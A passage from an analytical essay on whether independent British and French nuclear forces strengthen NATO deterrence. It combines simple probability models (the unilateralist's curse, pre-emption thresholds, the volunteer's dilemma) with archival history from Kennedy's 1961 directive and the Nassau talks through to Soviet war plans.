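Kahn tempered his warning with the hope that every small accident would bring pressure to reform the system, though this depends on the first accident being small. He also guessed that the world might have thirty or forty years before the system reached breaking point. The system has now lasted more than sixty, which is some evidence that he overrated the danger.

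### When the most mistaken government decides

A government can also launch wrongly after careful thought. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named a problem of this kind the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several people share the same aims and any one of them can take some action alone. Each judges honestly, but with some error, whether the action would do good. The action goes ahead if even one of them favours it, so the outcome depends on whoever makes the largest error in its favour.

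Suppose that a nuclear strike on an invader's bases would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each allied government estimates this value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. A single government has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the strike is worthwhile. If three governments judge independently and each can act alone, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 40 per cent. The risk rises even though no government is biased, because the highest of the three estimates is, on average, about 0.85 too high.

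Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by voting. If the three governments needed a majority, the chance of a wrongful strike would fall to about 7 per cent, less than half the risk with a single government. Having more governments decide therefore makes a mistake less likely, provided that none can act alone. But the case for second centres depends on each centre being able to act alone. In the earlier example of a doubted guarantor and two allies, majority voting would cut the chance of retaliation from 0.271 to 0.028.

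The curse matters less when the action is obviously terrible. If the strike's true value were −3 instead of −1, a single government would misjudge it about 0.13 per cent of the time, and at least one of three would do so about 0.4 per cent of the time. The risk still triples but remains very low, and few governments are likely to see nuclear war as a close decision. The assumption of shared aims is also doubtful. If France fired to save itself and thereby ruined West Germany, the French government might have made no error by its own standards.

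### Striking first at a weak force

McNamara warned that a vulnerable force whose independent use seemed likely would invite a first strike. A simple inequality shows when he was right. Let *q* now stand for the attacker's estimate of the chance that the ally will fire if left alone. Let *s* be the chance that the ally's force survives a first strike and retaliates, and *g* the chance that the guarantor retaliates if the ally cannot. If retaliation does the same damage in each case, striking first reduces the attacker's expected loss when

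s + (1 − s)g < q

If an ally's bombers have a 10 per cent chance of surviving a first strike and the guarantor would never retaliate, the attacker has a reason to strike first once it thinks the chance that the ally will use them exceeds 10 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the guarantor would retaliate, the threshold rises to 28 per cent. A submarine with a 90 per cent chance of surviving raises it to at least 90 per cent, even if the guarantor would never retaliate, so submarines are the best reply to this part of McNamara's case.

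The bomber figures are plausible. In the early 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, found that as few as 30 atomic bombs could severely damage the much larger American bomber force. France had 62 nuclear bombers in 1968, according to Hoell.

The guarantor's part in the inequality is a problem for advocates of second centres, because an ally needs its own force most when it cannot rely on the guarantor, which is also when an attacker has the least to fear from destroying that force. Hoell similarly concludes of the survivability effect that small arsenals in small countries complicate a first strike while the United States protects them, but become tempting targets if it doesn't.

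Submarines also take a long time to build. France had bombers in service for seven years before its first missile submarine, and a country starting today would have no missile submarines to protect it while it was still making its first warheads. Betts (2025) warns that an independent force could tempt the local enemy to consider attacking before the weapons were ready. In the early 1960s, some American officials similarly feared that a West German bomb might provoke a Soviet first strike. The argument that submarines reduce this danger is therefore much stronger for Britain and France today than for a country considering its own nuclear weapons.

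### Losing control of a war

McNamara's plan for central control required Soviet leaders to have cities left to lose and someone in Moscow to be alive to make a deal. According to Hoell, British plans for acting alone focused from 1962 on destroying Moscow, because officials saw the city as the centre of Soviet state power. A successful British strike would have killed many of the people with whom Washington hoped to negotiate an end to the war.

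A small force is also hard to use in small amounts. A government with one submarine on patrol could fire a single missile as a warning, but the launch would reveal the boat's position and put its remaining missiles at risk, which gives the government a reason to fire all of them or none. In the Cold War, Britain could have moved its nuclear-capable aircraft or land-based weapons towards the front as a signal without exposing its submarine. It later retired those weapons and relied on the Trident submarine system for every nuclear task. France kept its nuclear-capable aircraft, so it can give a warning from the air while its submarines stay hidden.

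The advocates' best reply is that if Britain fires only because the United States has stayed out, there is no controlled American campaign for it to ruin. The danger arises when both countries are fighting, and joint planning can reduce it then. Britain assigned its Polaris submarines to NATO but kept the right to withdraw them in an emergency. That right weakens the argument about joint planning, because a British prime minister would be likely to use it in a nuclear war in Europe.

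It is also doubtful that McNamara's plan offered much control in the first place. It required Soviet leaders to recognise a nuclear attack on dozens of their bases as restrained while their communications were failing and fallout was drifting over their towns. A British missile heading for Moscow would have made that harder, but it might have been difficult even without one.

### The trigger

De Gaulle saw an advantage in the loss of control that worried McNamara. If the United States hesitated to defend Europe with nuclear weapons, France could use its own and draw the Americans in. De Gaulle described the French force as "a triggering and driving force" and "the starter", although others in his circle, including his prime minister Michel Debré, rejected the idea.

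Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, thought this possibility was the real reason for American opposition to national nuclear forces. In a 1963 article that Hoell quotes, he wrote that Americans did not want to be "drawn into a nuclear war against our will". He proposed coordinating the allied forces politically, because he doubted that the alliance needed to keep all nuclear weapons under one country's control.

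If France fired at the Soviet Union while the United States held back, Soviet commanders would have to decide whether this was a French attack or the beginning of a NATO attack. If they expected the Americans to follow, they would have a reason to destroy American missiles before they could be launched. American commanders could foresee this, which would give them a reason to fire first. The French strike might then trigger a war that neither superpower had wanted, because each feared that the other was about to attack.

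Both superpowers would also have had strong reasons to prevent this. Soviet leaders could have retaliated against France alone, and an American president could have told them that the United States had no part in the attack. In a 1967 address, Wohlstetter argued on technical grounds that the defects of small nuclear forces limited their ability to set one major power against another.

Even a trigger that would fail in wartime might help to deter an attack if Soviet leaders could not be sure that it would fail. A small ally could in this way make its own vital interests vital to a large one, as Beaufre wanted. But the trigger also increases the large ally's risk of accidental war. Suppose that a wrongful launch by either of two allies has an even chance of drawing in the United States. At the assumed accident rate, America's 50-year risk of entering a nuclear war by mistake rises from 4.9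 to 9.5 per cent, with about half of the total coming from Britain and France. France gains some protection in return for its share of the danger, whereas the United States gains much less. This largely explains why de Gaulle welcomed the trigger and Washington feared it.

### Wars that a third party starts

The *Time* essay used "catalytic" for the trigger that French officials had in mind, a strike by a smaller power that forces a bigger one to defend it. Kahn used *catalytic war* more broadly, for a war between two countries that a third party starts or worsens for its own purposes. Neither country may know who fired, and the victim may blame a great power for somebody else's attack. *Time* mentioned a novel with this plot, in which China hides bombs in New York and Moscow and sets them off by radio, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroy each other in revenge.

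Kahn asked how a nation should react if missiles from Polaris-type submarines destroyed two of its cities. If several countries owned such submarines, the victim might not be able to tell which one had attacked. He thought an obvious suspect could make matters worse, because another country could then attack with less fear of punishment.

Submarines are the best answer to pre-emption, but they make catalytic war easier, because an enemy that cannot find a submarine may not know whose it is either. The problem is especially acute for Britain, which uses the same Trident missile as the United States. Russian radar operators who detected a launch from the Atlantic could struggle to tell whether the missile was British or American.

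It is still hard to imagine Britain or France deliberately trying to pass off its own nuclear strike as American. Either government would risk its own destruction if Moscow did not blame Washington alone. In 1980, for example, only three Western countries had missile submarines, and the Soviet Union could have retaliated against all of them. The more plausible danger is that Britain fires in its own defence and Russia mistakes this for an American attack.

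Kahn also worried about the opposite deception, in which a large power fakes a missile launch by a small one. A large country usually finds it hard to portray a small neighbour as a threat, but if the neighbour has nuclear weapons, a faked launch could provide an excuse to disarm it by force. Kahn thought many people would even applaud. A guarantor offers some protection, since an attack on French nuclear bases would still be an attack on a US ally, whatever the excuse.

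### The N+1 country

Strategists in the late 1950s called the spread of nuclear weapons the "Nth country problem". Wohlstetter (1961), in *Nuclear Sharing*, wrote about NATO and the "N+1 country". A new nuclear power and its friends tend to see no harm in its own weapons and to see the danger in the next country to acquire them. Britain could think this about France, and France about West Germany. Wohlstetter thought the trouble began with country N itself, because an ally that built its own force could weaken the alliance's unity and its defences against the main enemy.

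There is some evidence that one country's nuclear force encourages others to seek their own. Britain's 1957 defence white paper, which publicly set out the argument for a national nuclear force, further encouraged the French programme. A few years later, a letter in the name of the American Secretary of State warned that a joint British and French force would make it much harder to contain pressure for a German one.

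Nuclear weapons did not spread from state to state as people had feared. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that a dozen or more states would need perhaps six years to acquire them. After Britain, only France, China and India had carried out a nuclear test by 1976. Wohlstetter wrote that year that such forecasts had counted the countries able to build a bomb and largely ignored whether they wanted one. Alliances and security guarantees had reduced the demand for nuclear weapons.

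His explanation supports both sides of the debate. An ally's decision to have its own bomb suggests that guarantees are not enough, and Hoell accepts that this lends legitimacy to the idea that a country cannot be secure without nuclear weapons. But if the American guarantee is weakening anyway, British or French protection might persuade Germany or Poland not to build their own.

The argument is stronger against new decision centres than against the existing ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states and commits most other countries to not acquiring nuclear weapons. A new European nuclear power would have to leave the treaty, and Betts expects international criticism and sanctions to follow. The new weapons would also be hard to get rid of later because, as Kahn pointed out, it is easier to persuade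 a government not to acquire nuclear weapons than to give up the ones it has.

### When a backup makes things worse

Supporters of second centres often think of them as backups for Washington. Experts proposed a similar idea after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) explained why more guards might provide less security. What Sagan called common-mode error can defeat every layer of protection at once. Guards may also shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the work, or overcompensate by taking greater risks because they feel safer.

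Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three explanations, including common-mode error. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear weapons, applied Sagan's argument to Pakistan, where a second nuclear arsenal outside the normal depots might be meant as a safeguard but could create new dangers.

Comparing governments to guards is imperfect but useful. Since the 1960s Britain has hosted an early-warning station at Fylingdales that also serves the United States, and a false reading there could mislead both countries. Such shared errors would make the total risk of a wrongful launch lower than the 13.9 per cent for three independent centres, but they would also make it more likely that two countries would launch wrongly at the same time. Overcompensation resembles Kahn's fear that countries with nuclear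 weapons would neglect their conventional forces and have only nuclear threats to use in a small crisis.

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published a well-known mathematical model of shirking, the *volunteer's dilemma*. Each of N people gains U if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses K, which is less than U. A person alone would certainly act, but in a group each person would prefer somebody else to do it.

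Suppose everyone acts with the same probability, and let *w* be the probability that any one person waits. Acting yields U − K for certain. Waiting yields U unless all the others wait too, so it is worth U(1 − wᴺ⁻¹) on average. In equilibrium the two are equal, which means that wᴺ⁻¹ = K/U. The probability that nobody acts is then

wᴺ = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

A larger group is less likely to produce a volunteer. If a volunteer gives up half the benefit by acting, the probability that nobody volunteers is 25 per cent with two people and 35 per cent with three.

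Diekmann's model was about bystanders, so applying it to nuclear allies is an extrapolation. In a hypothetical case, Russia invades a NATO member without nuclear weapons. The American, British and French governments all want somebody to retaliate, but each would prefer Russia to strike back at another country. On the figures above, retaliation would be certain if the United States were the alliance's only nuclear power, but only 65 per cent likely with all three. This is a more precise version of the worry that allied weapons could give the guarantor an excuse to do less.

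The calculation applies only if the guarantor would have retaliated had it been the only one able to. If the United States thinks retaliating would do it more harm than good, it won't retaliate whether or not its allies have nuclear weapons, so their weapons cannot make it less willing. The governments are also unlikely to be in equal positions. A British study in 1955 suggested that ten thermonuclear weapons could destroy the country, so Britain would have more to lose than the United States by volunteering, though it might also have more to lose if nobody did. Allies can also agree in advance who should respond to what, which bystanders in the street usually cannot.

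The unilateralist's curse and the volunteer's dilemma apply to different situations, so both can hold even though the first predicts too much action and the second too little. The curse applies in a confusing crisis, when one government may wrongly think a strike would help. After an unmistakable attack, all three governments may agree that somebody should respond and still wait for one another, which is the volunteer's dilemma. An alliance could therefore have more chances of a rash launch and less certainty of a deliberate one.

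### Comparing the gain with the risk

In the retaliation model, two independent allies raise the chance of retaliation by 17 percentage points when the guarantor is doubted, but by only 2 points when it is trusted. They raise the 50-year risk of a wrongful launch by 9 points in both cases, because radar faults and disobedient officers don't depend on how much anyone trusts the American president.

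These percentages can't be subtracted from one another, because retaliation matters only if deterrence is in question, while an accident can happen at any time. A more useful question is how many wars the allies would have to prevent to justify the added risk. At the assumed rate, they would add about one wrongful launch every 500 years. If that launch were as bad as the war they were meant to deter, they would need to prevent at least one such war every 500 years. If the launch were ten times as bad, they would need to prevent at least one every 50 years.

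Even a small risk of accidents therefore looks too high to people who trust the American guarantee, while people who distrust it might accept a much larger risk. The two groups could agree on how often accidents happen and still disagree about second centres, which probably explains much of the dispute. Hoell reads McNamara roughly this way, as taking a robust American guarantee for granted and seeing uncontrolled escalation as the main danger.

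The risk of pre-emption complicates this comparison because, unlike the risk of accidents, it grows as the guarantor becomes less reliable. Hoell therefore thinks that the absence of American protection strengthens McNamara's specific warnings about small forces, but not his conclusion. A vulnerable force may still be worth having if the alternative is no nuclear protection at all.

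## Allied documents: why Washington came to accept the British and French forces

In April 1961, a year before McNamara spoke in Athens, President Kennedy approved a policy on British and French nuclear weapons drafted by a group under Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State. The State Department's *Policy Directive* described it as desirable for the British to "phase out of the nuclear deterrent business" and barred officials from giving France any help in acquiring nuclear weapons.

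The directive's drafters worried much more about an ally starting a nuclear war than about an ally stopping one. They thought it "most important" that the United States could veto the use of any other country's nuclear weapons in Europe. They also thought it vital that no ally could veto the use of most American nuclear weapons, but they were quite prepared to let Europeans veto the use of American weapons based in Europe.

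Washington was divided over whether to give France nuclear help. In an April 1962 memorandum quoted by Hoell, the State Department planner Henry Owen wrote that the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs favoured it and that his own department opposed it. Supporters argued that France could spend the money it saved on conventional forces. McNamara's department was therefore leaning towards helping the French force a few weeks before he told the allies that such forces were not credible.

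Most of the ministers in Athens assumed that McNamara meant France. On 24 May Foy Kohler, the State Department's senior official for Europe, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk in a memorandum that the remarks applied "with equal force to the British". McNamara later denied that he had been talking about Britain. The memorandum shows that Kohler read the speech as a case against both forces, in line with the directive, but it doesn't prove what McNamara had in mind.

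### Nassau

Within months Washington had an easy way to carry out the policy. Britain was relying on Skybolt, an American air-launched missile, to keep its bombers useful against improving Soviet defences, and in late 1962 McNamara wanted to cancel it. Under the directive, if the United States did not need Skybolt for itself, it was not to prolong the life of the British bombers "by this or other means". Kennedy could eventually have ended the British force by cancelling Skybolt and offering no replacement.

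On 10 December Kennedy met Rusk, McNamara and Bundy to review the matter. According to the White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962), McNamara planned to offer the British three other ways of meeting their needs, including paying for the rest of Skybolt's development themselves. Kennedy's advisers had thus set the directive aside a week before he met Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, at Nassau in the Bahamas.

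The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962) records the talks between Kennedy and Macmillan on 19 December, where much of the argument was about Germany. Kennedy said the United States had refused to help France because helping would increase pressure in West Germany for nuclear weapons, and because any other country that built a bomb would then expect help too. He thought giving Polaris to Britain alone would cause similar trouble and confirm de Gaulle's opinion of America. Macmillan was less worried. He had said in his opening remarks that the main allies understood Britain's special position as a kind of founder of the nuclear enterprise. Lord Home, his foreign secretary, thought a row with France would do NATO far less damage than a rift between Britain and the United States.

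Kennedy took a very different line on deterrence from McNamara's at Ann Arbor. With McNamara in the room, he told Macmillan that Skybolt should be able to deter Khrushchev, since twenty missiles in Cuba had had a deterrent effect on the United States. The comparison gives only limited support to the case for second centres, because the missiles in Cuba belonged to a superpower with more of them at home, and because Kennedy was trying to persuade Macmillan to keep Skybolt. But two months after the Cuban crisis, he evidently did not regard a small number of weapons as negligible. Macmillan was more dismissive. He said the arrangements under discussion were in a sense gestures, because only American power was real.

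Kennedy and Macmillan settled on Polaris. Under the *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, published by the American Presidency Project, the United States would supply the missiles, and Britain would build the submarines and warheads. Britain would assign the force to NATO and target it under NATO's plans, except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. This exception kept Britain as a separate decision centre. The two leaders repeated McNamara's claim that strategic defence was indivisible, and added that unity was the West's best protection "in all ordinary circumstances of crisis or danger". That qualification seems to leave little of McNamara's principle in practice, since a crisis in which a prime minister was considering nuclear weapons would hardly be ordinary.

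Macmillan had a precedent for taking forces back. In 1940 the British army in France was under French command until, by Macmillan's account, Churchill had to order the army's commander to save it by heading for the Channel ports. Macmillan said he had tactfully not mentioned this example to de Gaulle. It supports the exception well, but it is awkward because France, the ally the British left behind, surrendered within weeks.

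Kennedy gave way mainly to keep Macmillan in office, and his decision had little to do with Soviet calculations. Hoell bases this account on a report that the political scientist Richard Neustadt wrote for the president in 1963. Macmillan let Kennedy believe that he would resign if he went home without Polaris, and the administration feared that a less dependable Labour government would follow. In the autumn before the conference, Rusk had asked his colleagues, "do you want to take Macmillan away and leave us nobody?" A French source supports this account. Eight days after the conference, Kennedy told France's ambassador that he was very worried about Macmillan's future and that his possible successors could pull British troops out of the continent.

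### The offer to de Gaulle

Kennedy tried to limit the damage by offering Polaris to France as well. Hoell calls the terms identical to Britain's, but TIME's *France The Cautious Amorist* reported at the time that officials would only call them "similar". Even identical terms would have been much less useful to France, which had neither submarines nor suitable warheads for the missiles. The American report of 1963 described the offer as "insulting" for this reason. One of Kennedy's aides said the president mainly wanted to start a negotiation that might also have led to warheads and submarines.

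Over lunch on his yacht on 29 December, Kennedy explained the offer to the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand. Alphand (1962) reported in *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville* that Kennedy said French submarines would not need foreign radio systems and would have French crews, who would follow only French orders if France's paramount interests were under threat. Kennedy gave Suez and Kuwait as examples of places where Britain or France might act alone. If the Soviet Union then threatened that country with missiles, he said, it could decide to use Polaris against Moscow or Kiev rather than submit to blackmail.

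Kennedy described something close to the later idea of a second centre, in which the United States stays out of a crisis and a smaller ally deters the Soviet Union by itself. But he was thinking of a country protecting itself in a quarrel outside Europe. He insisted that within Europe the United States would always use nuclear weapons to stop the East from taking control. He also had a reason to be generous, because he wanted de Gaulle to put off his decision. Even so, six months after Ann Arbor he told a foreign government that an independent French force could be justified, though not with the arguments Gallois was using in the French press that week.

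De Gaulle refused Washington's offer on 14 January 1963, and Washington did not improve it. That August, *Memorandum from Under Secretary of State George W. Ball to President Kennedy* (Ball, 1963) advised against another attempt. Ball expected de Gaulle to accept help only if it came without political conditions, and he thought such help would damage American interests in Europe and NATO.

### The multilateral force

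Kennedy and Macmillan had also promised at Nassau to work for a *multilateral force*. In the American version, this was to be a fleet of ships carrying Polaris missiles under NATO command, with crews from several member countries. Its main purpose was to satisfy West Germany without giving it a bomb. An American memorandum written after Nassau, which Hoell quotes, recommended pressing ahead "vigorously" because the fleet would absorb German and Italian demands and would suggest to both countries that the British and French Polaris forces might eventually end. Some officials still held the hope of 1961 after Nassau and thought of the planned British submarines as temporary.

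The American and British governments never agreed on what the force would be. At Nassau, Ball wanted mixed crews and no right of withdrawal, while the British wanted national contributions that each government could take back. Home said it was impossible to have fifteen fingers on the trigger, and Macmillan doubted that Germany would be satisfied with supplying one sailor in fifteen. Kennedy admitted to Alphand that he did not know who would command the force or who would decide to use it. He thought it essential to give the Germans and others *the impression* that they had a nuclear capability at their disposal.

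A letter of 6 April 1963 on the Polaris sale, reproduced in Hansard (1963), the record of the British parliament, repeated the promise. NATO never built the fleet, but Macmillan's exception has long outlasted that plan. Davis (2015) notes in *The British Bomb and NATO*, a study for a Stockholm peace research institute, that Tony Blair used the phrase about supreme national interests again when he wrote to President George W. Bush about Britain's submarines.

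### Kissinger's alternative

Kissinger's 1963 article, "NATO's Nuclear Dilemma", appeared in the magazine *The Reporter* two months after de Gaulle's refusal. He traced American opposition to the fear of being dragged into a nuclear war, and suggested that the alliance could have "several centers of decision coordinated politically" instead of a single strategic force. He wanted the United States to stop opposing the French programme and ignoring the British one, encourage both to serve a European purpose, and link them to American forces through joint planning. He argued that political direction would have to override the Pentagon's technical objections.

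The 1961 directive is good evidence for his diagnosis. Its drafters were relaxed about allies who could block nuclear use but determined to control allies who could begin it, as people afraid of a trigger would be. The documents from Nassau fit the diagnosis less well. Kennedy said he refused to help France because of Germany, and he told Alphand that France could fire at Moscow over a crisis that did not involve the United States. If he had chiefly feared a French trigger, he would have been unlikely to volunteer that example, unless he was sure it would never happen. The fear of a trigger and the fear of a German nuclear force overlap, because Germany was on the front line and had a claim to lost territory in the east, so its force was the trigger that most people worried about.

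Kissinger's proposal helps deterrence only if the allies coordinate their plans and targets closely while remaining visibly free to disagree about whether to fire. If political coordination worked perfectly, no ally would ever fire alone, so the extra centres would not make retaliation more likely. If it failed, Washington would again face the risk that an ally could draw it into a nuclear war.

### Secret help for France

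Two developments in 1969 weakened the American objections. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made Kennedy's argument that helping France would lead to a German bomb much less convincing. Richard Nixon also became president and appointed Kissinger as his national security adviser. According to Hoell, the new administration wanted to support the French force to strengthen the West against the Soviet Union.

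Tertrais's *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* (2011) dates Nixon's decision to help France to 1970. It discusses more than fifty declassified documents that the historian William Burr had just published. The political scientist Richard Ullman had revealed the programme more than twenty years before, but the documents showed that it had begun much earlier than historians had realised, according to History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance for French Nuclear* (2011). The help covered French ballistic missiles as well as nuclear weapons.

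The early help was cautious. According to summaries in the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*, Nixon was still authorising only limited, interim aid to the French missile programme in 1973, three years after the decision, while he ordered a review of nuclear policy towards France. In December 1974 a Pentagon official described the assistance so far, which by then included talks on nuclear safety, and set out ways to expand it (Walsh, 1974, *Memorandum from John B. Walsh to the Secretary of Defense*). Nobody outside the French government knows how much difference the help made. Burr told DefenceTalk that the French files remained closed, but that France "kept asking for more", which suggests that it found the help useful.

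Secret American aid to the French nuclear programme is the best evidence that Washington's policy had changed. In 1961 Kennedy had ordered officials not to help France get nuclear weapons, but by the early 1970s the United States was helping to improve them. The aid is weaker evidence of Washington's motive. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *French Nuclear History* lists a September 1973 conversation in which Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger discussed "possible concessions to France". They may have thought that a better French force would worry Moscow, or they may have been trying to win goodwill from a difficult ally. Because the aid was secret, it could strengthen French missiles but could not show the Soviet Union that Washington now welcomed a second decision centre.

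### How the Ottawa Declaration came about

Kissinger proposed an Atlantic declaration in a speech in April 1973. He originally wanted one text that could eventually include Japan, and there was later an attempt at a separate document on relations with the European Community. Only the NATO declaration was adopted, after fourteen months of negotiation. The conversation about concessions to France took place midway through the negotiations, but the archive's summary of it does not link it to the declaration.

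The allies quarrelled mainly over consultation. In October 1973, during the war in the Middle East, the United States had put its forces on alert without consulting its allies. At Kissinger's press conference in Ottawa, the first questioner said the alert had caused "a great deal of consternation" and asked whether the new declaration would prevent another. Kissinger would not promise that it would. According to the transcript in *North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting Adopts Declaration on Atlantic Relations* (1974), he expected that in rare emergencies the United States would have to act first and inform its allies as quickly as it could, and he thought any ally that analysed the October crisis would be grateful.

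Europeans had now found that an ally could take them to the edge of nuclear war without asking, the same complaint Kissinger had attributed to Americans in 1963. Countries can therefore be dragged into somebody else's war even with a single decision centre, and the risk falls on the allies who don't control the weapons. A British or French force does not remove that risk, since neither country could have cancelled the American alert. At most, it gives the country that owns it a stronger claim to be consulted.

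France and the United States argued about the paragraph on consultation almost to the end. Kissinger said the difficulty was whether consultation would be a legal obligation or just a habit of the alliance, and that a talk with the French foreign minister had settled it. Reporters also asked him about wiretaps, Portugal, Spain, Egypt and energy, but not about the sentence on the British and French nuclear forces, and he did not bring it up.

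### The doctrine in British papers

British ministers had been saying since 1956 that their weapons contributed to NATO's deterrent, but they had trouble explaining how. Davis quotes the annual defence white papers, in which the contribution was "substantial" in 1956, "modest" in 1957 and "increasingly significant" in 1958. The underlying problem, as the historian Lawrence Freedman described it in 1980, was that the United States could already carry out every nuclear task NATO needed.

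Britain eventually argued that only a separate government could provide a separate decision. Discussing the 1964 decision to continue with Polaris, Denis Healey said that an alliance deterred its enemy "enormously" more if it had more than one centre of decision for the first use of nuclear weapons. The Ministry of Defence made the argument to a parliamentary committee in a 1974 memorandum, the same year as the Ottawa Declaration. The Ministry said that Polaris gave NATO "a separate centre of decision-making in Europe" that the Soviets had to take into account, and that it insured the European allies against any weakening of the American guarantee.

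The memorandum left out the French force because France had not committed it to the alliance. That was an odd reason, because if a second centre is valuable for its freedom to act when Washington does not, a force outside NATO's plans has a better claim to be included than one whose targets NATO helps to choose. But France had promised its neighbours much less than Britain had, so Moscow could more easily imagine France staying out of a war over West Germany.

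In 1978 two senior officials, Anthony Duff and Ronald Mason, completed a top secret study of what should replace Polaris. Hoell lists the four purposes that they gave for a British force:

- to add to NATO's nuclear forces;
- to provide a European nuclear power in case the United States hesitated in a crisis or reduced its guarantee;
- to defend Britain alone if collective security failed;
- to influence American thinking about nuclear weapons.

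The study is useful because Duff and Mason wrote it in secret for a few ministers. They did not need to flatter allies or persuade voters, yet they made the same argument about American hesitation that the ministry had made in public. This suggests that officials believed the argument but did not think it was sufficient, since influence in Washington has nothing to do with Soviet fears.

Francis Pym, the defence secretary, gave the fullest public version of this argument in January 1980. He told the House of Commons that Soviet leaders would have to see a greater chance of nuclear use with two decision-makers than with one, so their risk would be "inescapably higher and less calculable". The risk is higher as long as Britain might fire when the United States does not. Whether it is also harder to calculate depends on how well Soviet leaders understand the two governments. Pym admitted that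 the decision to use nuclear weapons would be as agonising for Britain as for America, but he thought aggression in Europe might threaten Britain's survival more closely. This gave Soviet leaders some reason to take a separate British decision seriously.

In its paper on Trident, published that July, the ministry stated that the force had to include long-range strategic weapons, besides being able to pose a massive threat alone. If a country had only short-range nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union could answer them with strategic ones at no risk to itself. The country would know this, and Soviet leaders would know that it did, so they could be fairly confident that it would never fire. The ministry also warned that if Britain bought a force with only a modest chance of doing intolerable damage, Soviet leaders might conclude that there was only a modest chance that Britain would have the resolve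 to use it. McNamara had said much the same about weak forces in 1962. The British government accepted his point and concluded that it should buy a stronger force.

All these papers contain deductions about what a sensible opponent would have to think. They are good evidence of how British officials reasoned and what they decided to buy, but they cannot show whether anyone in Moscow reasoned the same way.

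The doctrine was also embarrassing to explain. A minister who described when Britain would fire alone would have to describe how the American guarantee might fail, and admit that Britain might depart from the joint plans on which NATO's policy depended. Freedman wrote that officials responded with an "embarrassed and resolute silence". Davis considers it inconceivable that Britain would use Trident against American opposition. The doctrine requires only that the United States hesitate, not that it oppose a British strike, but a president who had decided not to fire would probably object very strongly to a strike that might bring Soviet missiles down on American cities.

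### Courtesy and status

There is some reason to think that the United States was merely being polite at Ottawa about forces it could not remove. The statement on nuclear forces is a subordinate clause, Davis calls it "less than ringing", and Kissinger said in Ottawa that the declaration did not create legal obligations. Washington also had no means of disarming France.

Courtesy explains the wording of the declaration but very little of the policy behind it. Kennedy could have let the British force expire in 1962, but he saved it. His successors kept supplying it, and in 1980 the Carter administration agreed to supply Trident as the replacement for Polaris. Courtesy does not explain the help to France either, because Washington kept that help secret and so gained no public credit for it.

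But American officials could value the forces for reasons other than deterrence. Franklin Miller, a former senior White House official on defence policy, claimed in 2010 that both governments had believed during the Cold War that two centres complicated Soviet decisions. Two years earlier he had mentioned a different benefit, saying that the United States was often alone in defending nuclear weapons at disarmament talks and that it was "always useful to have someone else in the dock with you".

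The order of events gives critics of the British and French forces a better argument. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947, two years before NATO existed, so its aim cannot have been to give the alliance a second decision centre. Its 1956 white paper linked the size of its contribution to its "standing as a world power". Pierre Mendès-France, the French prime minister in 1954 and 1955, said that a country without the bomb was "nothing in international negotiations". Neustadt thought the exception in the Nassau agreement preserved "the precious symbolism" of independence. On this view, officials acquired the forces for prestige and later found a more respectable justification for them.

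Fear of being left without American help was there from the beginning, even though the doctrine came after the forces. Clement Attlee's government decided to build a bomb in 1947, after Congress had abruptly ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, and de Gaulle's doubts about American protection grew once Soviet missiles could reach the United States. Prestige also cannot easily explain why Britain chose submarines in 1980 that could do enormous damage without American help. A few bombers or short-range missiles would have kept it a nuclear power for much less money. The submarines make more sense as the choice of a country that thought it might one day have to fire alone.

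## Soviet and Russian documents: whether the adversary counted separate decision-makers

Francis Pym's 1980 argument holds only if Soviet leaders reasoned as he said they must. If they did, then by Hoell's test their war plans, exercises and deployments should have allowed for a British or French strike without an American one.

The worst case for the alliance would be an attacker who wrongly believes that London and Paris will copy Washington. In the earlier example of a doubted guarantor and two independent allies, this attacker goes ahead because it puts the chance of retaliation at 0.1 when it is really 0.271. The allied forces then fail to deter the attack, but make nuclear retaliation nearly three times as likely as the attacker supposed.

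### Public commentary in the 1960s

Soviet newspapers and journals are the easiest place to look. Wolfe's RAND Corporation paper *Soviet Commentary on the French "Force de Frappe"* (1965) surveyed the main themes of Soviet reactions to the French force soon after its first bombers entered service.

A Soviet article attacking the French force might show real concern about it, or it might be aimed at French readers, to encourage opposition to the bomb or play on French quarrels with Washington. Moscow had reasons for both, since de Gaulle was building weapons that could hit Soviet cities while loosening France's ties with NATO. Neither reading establishes whether Moscow counted France as a separate decision-maker, because a writer could sincerely dislike the French bomb and still assume that France would never use it alone.

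Soviet planners also had technical grounds for ignoring France at this stage. *Unfit for purpose*, an article in *Cold War History*, argues that no relevant ally or adversary found French nuclear threats credible before 1974. The French air force staff calculated in 1959 that France would need at least 316 bombers to get through Soviet air defences alone, and its front-line squadrons later had 36. *Unfit for purpose* calculates that those aircraft could not reach Moscow even after refuelling in flight. If Soviet officials ignored such a force, that is little evidence of how they would have regarded French submarines ten years later.

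### The 1964 plan to reach Lyon

Secret military plans are better evidence than newspapers because nobody wrote them to influence French voters. In 1964 the Soviet General Staff drew up a plan for the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with its Eastern European satellites. Researchers later found it in the Czech military archives in Prague. According to the Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe*, the General Staff assumed that NATO would strike first, that a Soviet-led offensive would then reach the Lyon area, deep inside France, within nine days, and that both sides would use nuclear weapons as a matter of routine.

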